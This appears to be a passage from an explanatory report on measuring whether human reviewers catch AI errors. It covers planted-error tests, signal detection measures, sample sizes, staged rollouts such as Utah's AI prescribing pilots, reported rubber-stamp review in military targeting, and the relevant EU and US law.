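A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, fitted the data well. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has this reliability:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Doubling a test with a reliability of 0.7, for example, raises it to 1.4 / 1.7, or about 0.82.

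The test needed about 100 projected threats per officer to reach a reliability of 0.7 while officers were detecting fewer than 90% on average. In the last six months of the study it needed 189, because so many officers scored near the top that their scores hardly distinguished them. In that period, no officer saw the 728 threats needed for a reliability of 0.9. The officers may have become better at finding threats, or they may have learned to recognise the library's pictures. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the pictures that nearly everybody detects.

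A reliable score could still measure the wrong skill, so they also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests in which people carried real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who detected more projected threats also found more of the real items. The average officer found 79% of the real items, and an officer whose score was one standard deviation above average would be expected to find about 85%. Officers detected a smaller share of real items than of projected ones, so a score of 90% does not mean that an officer will find 90% of real threats.

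The airport's records don't show how often officers suspected a threat in a harmless bag, a gap that an AI version should avoid. The system gave only total counts of rejected bags, many of which broke the rules on liquids or electronics. An officer could therefore improve a score just by pressing the button more often.

Some projected threats also look fake. A bomb may appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an angle that doesn't match the objects around it. In an earlier study by the same group, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), officers rated 600 images and judged that 34% of the airport's projections contained such a flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected into bags.

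Riz à Porta and colleagues then had 83 other officers search the same images. Threats at an odd angle were easier to find, but those that seemed to pass through objects were not. Without the oddly angled threats, officers at the airport would have missed 12.8% of projected threats instead of 11.7%, so these images inflated the scores only slightly. Airports can avoid most of them by projecting threats into moderately full bags.

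### Planting AI errors in daily work

A hospital could copy the airports by occasionally showing reviewers a wrong recommendation, recording what they do and then telling them the correct answer. But it should be wary of planting wrong advice about real patients, even if the software corrects it seconds later. A doctor may keep thinking about a wrong diagnosis, whereas an airport officer can look at a bag afresh once the projected bomb has gone. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, people kept making a simulated AI's mistakes after they stopped receiving its advice.

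The method that Evans and colleagues used for mammograms is safer. They took old cases with known outcomes and gave them fictitious names, birth dates and identification numbers. An ethics board approved the study and the radiologists consented. The researchers blocked the cases from official reports, and a radiologist who tried to file an abnormal finding was told that the case was a test. None reported recognising a test case before being told. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use the method as a routine audit.

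To test the review of AI advice, the hospital would attach wrong recommendations to some of these old cases and right ones to others. The cases with right recommendations would let it measure the false override rate, which is missing from the airport's records. The software must stop test cases from producing prescriptions, letters or bills, and keep them out of the data that developers use to retrain the AI. As soon as the reviewer decides, it should reveal that the case was a test and show the right answer and the evidence for it. As with covert tests, the head of a department should be able to stop the tests when real patients need the staff, and armed forces should keep planted errors on a closed exercise network.

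Planting errors may also improve detection, but perhaps only of similar errors. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues' *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), students looked for a rare T or O among other letters. Adding 50 trials with a known target helped them find more of the real ones. The added trials helped more with a letter the more often it appeared in them, and did not help with a letter that never appeared. Chen and Howe describe a similar result from Wolfe's group, in which frequent water bottles did not help people find rare guns. A hospital should therefore plant every serious kind of mistake that its AI is known to make, as it should in training.

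Planting many errors would change the behaviour that the hospital wants to measure. Chen and Howe tested having one person read each image instead of two, with enough planted targets to raise the share of images containing a target from the usual 4% to 44%. In the version with imitation tumours, readers found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and they were not clearly better at telling images with targets from those without.

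Suppose an AI is wrong in 0.2% of cases and a hospital plants errors in another 2%. Reviewers then see eleven times as many errors as before, and the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues. The hospital should either keep planting errors at that rate or plant so few that reviewers hardly notice the difference.

### Telling suspicion from skill

Suppose the hospital warns its reviewers that the AI makes mistakes. They then catch 75% of planted errors, up from 60%, but they also reject 12% of correct advice, up from 5%.

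Signal detection theory can show whether reviewers only became more suspicious, as in the earlier example of a training course. It assumes that each recommendation causes some degree of suspicion, and that the reviewer rejects it if the suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong recommendations cause more suspicion on average, but some right ones cause more than some wrong ones. Plotted separately, the suspicion levels for right and wrong recommendations form two overlapping bell curves, which the simplest version of the theory assumes are equally wide.

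Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. Reviewers with a high criterion reject advice only when they are very suspicious. Both come from the two measured rates:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)]

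Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, which any spreadsheet can calculate. It is 0 for 50%, positive for higher percentages and negative for lower ones. Before the warning, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(5%) is −1.64, so d′ is 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.90, and c is half of 1.64 − 0.25, or about 0.70. The last row of the table shows what real improvement would have looked like.

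| | Wrong advice caught | Right advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| After the warning | 75% | 12% | 1.85 | 0.25 |
| Same catch rate, no extra false overrides | 75% | 5% | 2.32 | 0.49 |

The warning lowered the reviewers' threshold for rejecting advice but left their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell wrong advice from right, almost unchanged. If the AI gives 200 wrong recommendations in 10,000, reviewers now catch 30 more of the wrong ones and reject 686 more of the right ones. The warning is worthwhile only if missing an error does at least 23 times as much harm as rejecting a correct recommendation.

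The radiologists reading mammograms recalled 27% of the healthy women in the session with many cancers, compared with 20% in daily work. The same calculation gives a criterion of −0.28 in the session and 0.16 in daily work, the shift that Caruso and colleagues would predict. Sensitivity was also lower in daily work (1.37, compared with 1.79), but with only 50 cancers this difference could be due to chance.

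Managers shouldn't read much into small changes in d′. If the two bell curves have different widths, d′ can change a little when only the threshold moves.

### How many planted errors are enough

If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate could be from about 50% to 69% (95% confidence interval). Detecting a change in that rate takes more planted errors. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75%, the hospital needs about 150 before the warning and another 150 after it. To detect a rise to only 65%, it needs nearly 1,500 each time. It also needs about 250 correct recommendations each time to detect a rise in false overrides from 5% to 12%.

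These numbers assume that every result is independent. The hospital would need about 290 planted errors in each period, rather than 150, if each reviewer saw ten of them, results from the same reviewer were correlated at 0.1, and different reviewers took part before and after the warning. Using the same reviewers in both periods may reduce the number needed, because the differences between them partly cancel out.

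Sensitivity (d′) is harder to estimate precisely than either rate. With 100 planted errors and 1,000 right recommendations in each period, the margin of error for a change in d′ is about ±0.4. The hospital in the example could rule out a large improvement, but not a modest one.

Reliable scores for individuals take the longest to obtain. A pharmacist who reviews 50 recommendations a day, with errors planted in 2% of them, sees one planted error a day. If pharmacists differ from one another about as much as the airport officers did, that pharmacist's score will reach a reliability of 0.8 after roughly a year of work. A doctor who reviews five recommendations a day would need about ten years. Planted errors in daily work are therefore better for judging teams than individuals, as are detection rates in colonoscopy.

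### Reviewing finished cases again

To estimate how often the AI is really wrong, which planted errors can't show, an organisation can have someone rejudge a random sample of finished cases without seeing the AI's advice or the first reviewer's decision. The audit of default judgments in Los Angeles also re-examined finished cases. The sample has to include cases where the reviewer accepted the advice, because all the missed errors are among them.

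In the main example, a random sample of 1,000 cases would contain about 20 wrong recommendations, of which the reviewers had caught 12. That puts the AI's error rate between 1.3% and 3.1%, which is precise enough for many purposes, but leaves the catch rate anywhere from 39% to 78%. An organisation can therefore estimate the error rate from the sample and the catch rate from planted errors, then combine them to estimate how many errors get through. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, this estimate will be too low.

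The second judgement can be wrong too. Second reviewers as good as the original ones would find perhaps five of the roughly eight missed errors in the sample, and would also object to about ten correct recommendations. Two thirds of their objections would then be false alarms, so a specialist has to settle each disagreement. Even the specialist will miss errors in the file itself, such as a mislabelled blood sample.

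### Introducing a safeguard in stages

Comparing the catch rate before and after a change doesn't show that the change caused any difference. The Polish colonoscopy study had the same weakness. An organisation can avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets the new safeguard first.

Suppose a hospital wants its doctors to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. It could randomly choose which cases follow the new procedure, as the Madrid trial did with the AI's suggestions. This gives the most precise comparison, because the same doctors work with and without the procedure. But a habit they learn in one case may carry over to the next, which would make the procedure look less effective than it is. The hospital should randomise whole wards if it is testing something that doctors can't forget between cases, such as a training course.

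In a staggered introduction, every ward gets the safeguard, but in random order. With 12 wards, two could start each month for six months. The hospital plants errors in all 12 from the beginning, and each month compares the wards that have started with those still waiting. If the vendor updates the AI in the third month, the update affects both groups, so it doesn't distort the comparison much.

This design is easier for staff to accept, since everyone eventually gets the safeguard. But with only twelve wards, one unusually careful ward can distort the result. Nurses and doctors who move between wards take what they have learned with them. After six months there is no ward left to compare with, so the hospital can't tell whether the benefit lasts. And if the hospital introduces a course and a new screen together, it won't know which of them helped.

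### Learning from breakdowns

Sometimes a fault causes an AI to give wrong advice without anyone planting it, as happened at the child welfare hotline. Researchers can then see how staff treat real errors on the job, which no laboratory test can show. To make this possible, the organisation must have stored what the AI displayed in each case and the data it used. Once the developer has fixed the fault, the organisation can rerun the old data to find out which recommendations were wrong and what they should have been.

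The analyst compares how often staff followed the wrong recommendations with how often they followed the right ones in similar cases. Cases from after staff first heard about the fault belong in a separate group, because staff were more alert by then. The main weakness of this method is that the analyst can't choose which errors occur. A fault that gives every newborn the weight of an adult is easy to notice, so a high catch rate for it is weak evidence that staff would catch subtler mistakes.

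During a complete outage, staff work without the AI, so the hospital can compare their error rate with the rates in the weeks before and after. However, the failure that stopped the AI may also have cut off patients' records, and managers may have called in extra staff. Either could change the error rate, and an outage of a few hours will rarely include enough cases to separate these effects from the effect of losing the AI.

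### Following what happened to people

The most convincing evidence that the safeguards work would be a fall in the number of people harmed. But an organisation sees only the result of the decision it took. If a doctor rejects the AI's advice to send a patient home, nobody finds out how the patient would have done at home. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

A hospital's records can leave the catch rate, the share of wrong AI recommendations that doctors reject, almost unknown, because they don't show what would have happened if the doctors had followed the recommendations they rejected. Suppose the AI recommends sending 1,000 emergency patients home. Doctors agree in 950 cases and admit the other 50. Of the 950 sent home, 19 come back seriously ill, so the doctors missed at least 19 wrong recommendations. If none of the 50 admitted patients would have become seriously ill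 at home, the doctors caught no errors. If all 50 would have, the doctors caught at most 50 of 69, or 72%.

Comparing strict and lenient doctors can narrow the range, provided that patients see whichever doctor is on duty. Suppose strict doctors admit 8% of the patients the AI would send home, and lenient doctors admit 2%. Of all the patients the AI would send home, 1.5% of those who see a strict doctor come back seriously ill, compared with 2.5% of those who see a lenient one. For every 1,000 of these patients, strict doctors admit 60 more and prevent 10 more serious returns, so about one in six of their extra admissions is useful. Economists have studied bail decisions in much the same way, by comparing strict and lenient judges.

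This comparison provides no information about patients whom even a lenient doctor would admit. The strict doctors may also give better instructions to the patients they send home, in which case their extra admissions prevented fewer than 10 returns. A hospital could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning patients to admission or discharge, but only where specialists consider both acceptable. It could not ethically send home a patient whom every doctor wants to admit, so it would still not learn how often its reviewers prevent the most serious errors.

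## Deciding how far to rely on the AI

Once an organisation has measured how well its AI and its reviewers perform, it has to decide what the AI may do. It can keep the AI out of a task, let it advise a reviewer who makes the decision, or require a second reviewer as well. It can also let the AI act by itself while people check a sample of its actions afterwards. The organisation should decide separately for each type of case, because an AI that is safe to use for adults' antibiotics may not be safe for children's chemotherapy.

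### A worked rule

No study provides thresholds that suit everyone, but an organisation can derive its own from the harm it is willing to accept. Suppose a hospital's AI recommends drug doses, and an audit of 10,000 recommendations finds 20 serious mistakes. When the pharmacists worked without the AI, 8 serious mistakes in 10,000 reached patients. The hospital decides that the AI must not raise that number, so reviewers have to catch at least 12 of the 20, or 60%. In general:

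minimum catch rate = 1 − (serious errors accepted / serious errors the AI makes)

The hospital also needs a limit on false overrides. Suppose it considers a serious dosing mistake 50 times as bad as the delay when a pharmacist rejects a correct recommendation. Catching 12 serious mistakes then offsets 600 delays, so review does more good than harm if pharmacists reject fewer than 600 of the other 9,980 recommendations, or about 6%.

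The hospital then plants serious errors and counts how many pharmacists catch. Single pharmacists catch 68 of 100, which is above 60%, but the true rate could be as low as 58%. Two pharmacists who check separately catch 82 of 100 between them, and their true rate is unlikely to be below 73%. They wrongly reject 40 of 1,000 correct doses, a rate that could be as high as 5.4%. The hospital should use the unfavourable end of each range, since patients bear the risk if the test results were better than the true rates by chance.

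| Permitted use | What the hospital requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic action, with sampling | At most 8 serious errors in 10,000 by the AI alone, and time to reverse them | Fails: the AI makes 20 |
| Advice to one reviewer | Catch rate of at least 60%, false overrides below 6% | Fails: the catch rate may be only 58% |
| Advice with a mandatory second review | The same limits for the pair | Passes: at least 73% and at most 5.4% |
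| No use | Applies if everything above fails | Not needed |

Automatic action would also need a lot of evidence. By the rule of three, the hospital would have to see about 3,750 representative cases without a serious mistake before it could conclude that such mistakes occurred in fewer than 8 in 10,000 cases.

The AI's error rate is uncertain too. Twenty mistakes in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate of 31 in 10,000, which would raise the minimum catch rate to 74%, and the pair would narrowly fail. The error rate and the catch rate are unlikely to both be at their worst, so the hospital could reasonably go ahead, but it should keep testing. If it could not find out which doses were right, it could not apply the rule and should not use the AI for doses.

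### When to suspend the AI

As with red-team results, the hospital should decide before launch what would make it stop using the AI.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A potentially fatal wrong dose reaches a patient | Stop using the AI for that drug until the hospital finds the cause |
| Pairs catch fewer than 35 of the month's 50 planted errors | Stop using the AI for doses until the pairs pass a new test |
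| The vendor changes the model | Stop until the new version passes the original tests |
| No second pharmacist is on duty | Work without the AI for that shift |

The threshold of 35 is a compromise. If pairs still catch 82% of errors, they have about a 1% chance of falling below 35 in any month. If their true rate has dropped to 60%, that chance is about 90%. A higher threshold would detect smaller declines but would also interrupt the hospital's work more often when performance had not declined.

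Any pharmacist on duty should be able to stop the AI on suspicion alone. Someone other than the manager who introduced the AI should decide whether to restart it.

### Loosening review in stages

Utah's pilot programme for AI prescribing shows how an organisation can relax review as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Nolla Health began letting an AI issue first prescriptions for acne. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it is issued. From then until the 500th patient, the physician reviews prescriptions after the AI has issued them, and after that checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin and does not handle severe acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*). Acne is a sensible place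 to start because, with these limits, most mistakes should do little harm.

The first two stages can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. The table gives the chance that a mistake occurs at least once, assuming one prescription per patient.

| How often the AI makes the mistake | In the first 100 patients | In the first 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 87% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 200 | 39% | 92% |
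| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |

The chances of discovering the mistake are this high only if the physician notices it every time it occurs. A physician who notices half of such mistakes has a 22% chance of finding the rarest kind within 500 patients.

In the last stage, sample size matters most. Suppose the service issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, the physician checks 20 of them, and a new fault makes 2% of all prescriptions wrong. If the physician notices half of the wrong ones in the sample, finding the fault will take five weeks on average, and by then about 100 patients will have had a wrong prescription.

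Utah set numerical conditions for a similar pilot by Legion, a company whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the AI's decisions on the first 250 requests, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, before the company can move to monthly sampling. Conditions like these are much better than a vague promise to review progress.

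But careless reviewers make it easier for the AI to meet these conditions. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10 of the first 250 requests. Physicians who catch nine of the mistakes agree with it 96.4% of the time, and the AI fails. Physicians who catch only four agree 98.4% of the time, so it passes and gets less supervision. Nolla's statement that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations has the same weakness. The remedy is to plant errors during the first stage and require a minimum catch rate as well as a minimum agreement rate. A dangerous drug combination should also count for more than a disagreement about tablet size, since the 99% condition allows up to nine disagreements of any kind.

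In another Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, and how often physicians appear to agree with it depends on how the company counts. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the company's physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommended renewals. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

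The higher figure may be fairer to the AI, because some first reviewers were probably too cautious. But accepting a renewal whenever either physician approves it also hides mistakes. If each physician independently catches 60% of wrong renewals, both will object to only 36% of them. Both figures are below the 98% that Utah requires of Legion, though the two companies may define agreement differently. The state has started an independent review of the data.

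Physicians disagree with one another, so even a perfect AI would not always agree with them. In *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Department of Commerce therefore expects companies to publish the rate of disagreement between the AI and physicians beside a measured rate among physicians, along with the results that allowed each move to a new stage.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, but the state refused. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal. They also said they could change or cancel it if it missed its safety benchmarks. Reviewing every renewal does protect patients, but how much depends on the share of the AI's errors that physicians catch, and the letter doesn't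 give that figure.

### When review existed mainly on paper

In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published an account of Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used early in the Gaza war to mark suspected militants as targets. The account was based on interviews with six anonymous intelligence officers. According to Keating, staff reportedly acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system, although it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. One officer told the magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

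According to the magazine, the army had tested several hundred of Lavender's selections, found about 90% of them correct, and then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If so, the army loosened review after a measurement, as Utah does, but it accepted enormous harm, since about 100 of every 1,000 people marked would have been marked wrongly. The test also measured only the system, not whether officers would notice those errors.

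The army rejected this account. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to verify each target independently. Even with that rule in place, some officers may have spent only 20 seconds verifying a target. The six officers' allegations are serious, but they cannot establish how the whole army worked.

A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible. The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, and officers had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. President Trump had suggested that Iran could be to blame. Reuters (2026) reported that the Pentagon said in March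 it was still investigating. As of September, the US military had still not officially accepted responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

AI's role in the strike is disputed. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people, and the article notes that reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt the target. But *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that an unreleased Pentagon review found overreliance on AI, as well as old imagery and staff cuts. Both accounts could be true if people relied on software for checks they had once done themselves.

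Three sources also told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings in the targeting software to verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, at least some people had reason to doubt the data, and a more visible warning would not have been enough. The software should have blocked the target until somebody compared it with a recent satellite image.

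Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting system, enabled strikes on 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Keating reports that its maker, Palantir, has since upgraded it to re-examine the underlying intelligence before it makes a recommendation, and US Central Command has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Such a check could catch an outdated record if it uses new images, but it will repeat the mistake if it uses only other databases that copied the same record.

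The public can't yet judge whether the changes address the causes. Lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg story that the Pentagon would withhold the report until at least 3 November. In *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Hudson (2026) argues that the Pentagon needs a rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. He notes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. An error rate of one in 1,000 would mean about 14 wrong strikes.

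A US Medicare pilot is a less deadly example of the problem. Since January 2026, doctors in six states have needed approval for 15 treatments, and technology companies use AI to assess their requests. If the AI recommends denial, a clinician at the company must review the case (Knowles, 2026, *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*). Knowles describes an 83-year-old man with severe back pain whose doctors requested a steroid injection three times and were denied each time. Doctors also report waiting four weeks for decisions that should take 72 hours, and say that some companies struggle to explain their denials.

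The agency that runs Medicare says it chose treatments prone to overuse or fraud, and that licensed clinicians, not machines, make the final decision to deny. Reviewing only denials makes sense because a wrong denial usually harms the patient more than a wrong approval. But the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, so their clinicians have a stake in the outcome. The complaints show that patients have had to wait, not that the denials were medically wrong or that clinicians approved them without reviewing them. To find out, Medicare could have independent doctors judge a random sample of denials without seeing the AI's assessment.

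### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act divides oversight duties between developers and users. Under Article 14, a developer must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, an organisation using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities.

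Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Organisations should check these dates against the final legal text. The Act does not apply to purely military systems, so it would not cover Lavender or Maven.

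An older EU rule that already applies, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where the law allows such decisions because of a contract or consent, people can ask for human intervention and contest the result. EU data protection authorities say that token human involvement is not enough to avoid the rule, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

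In the United States, some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. For software that does count as a device, the agency can ask for studies of how well people perform when using it. Utah cannot waive federal law, and it is unclear whether Nolla's system needs the agency's permission, a question the law professor Sara Gerke raised with ASCO AI in Oncology.

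None of these rules sets a minimum catch rate or generally requires an organisation to prove that its reviewers catch errors. The AI Act comes closest, because it requires oversight to be effective and developers to test their systems and manage the remaining risks. A regulator could reasonably ask for results from tests with planted errors as evidence. But an organisation could also argue that it has complied by training its reviewers, giving them authority and providing a stop button.

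### The case against oversight rules, and for keeping reviewers

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, made the best-known criticism of such rules in 2022. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. In his view, the policies also make things worse, because agencies can justify adopting a faulty or controversial system by pointing to the person who supervises it. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then be able to examine and approve the plan.

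In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how operators of automated systems can take the blame for failures even when they had little control over what went wrong. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018, for example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, but the software had also failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, and Uber had turned off the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

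Contracts can keep some responsibility with the developer. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm from the AI's output. A hospital could ask its vendors for the same terms. It should also record how much time and information each reviewer had, so that a later inquiry can tell whether a reviewer was careless or had an impossible job.

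Neither argument justifies removing the reviewers. The child welfare staff described earlier followed wrong scores less often than right ones, and people can sometimes stop a failure that no designer expected. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was false and did not pass it on. One success is little evidence of how often people succeed, but a system without anyone in his position could not have stopped the mistake. People who lose a benefit or a treatment also need someone who can hear facts the AI never received and change the decision.

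The force of Green's argument depends on what an agency would do if it could not rely on human oversight. If it would abandon a harmful system, having weak reviewers gives it a bad excuse to continue. If it would automate the decision anyway, even weak reviewers may prevent some harm, provided they don't cause more by overriding correct recommendations. An agency whose reviewers catch 40% of serious errors can have good reason to keep the reviewers, but it should publish that figure and decide what the AI may do assuming the other 60% of serious errors will take effect.
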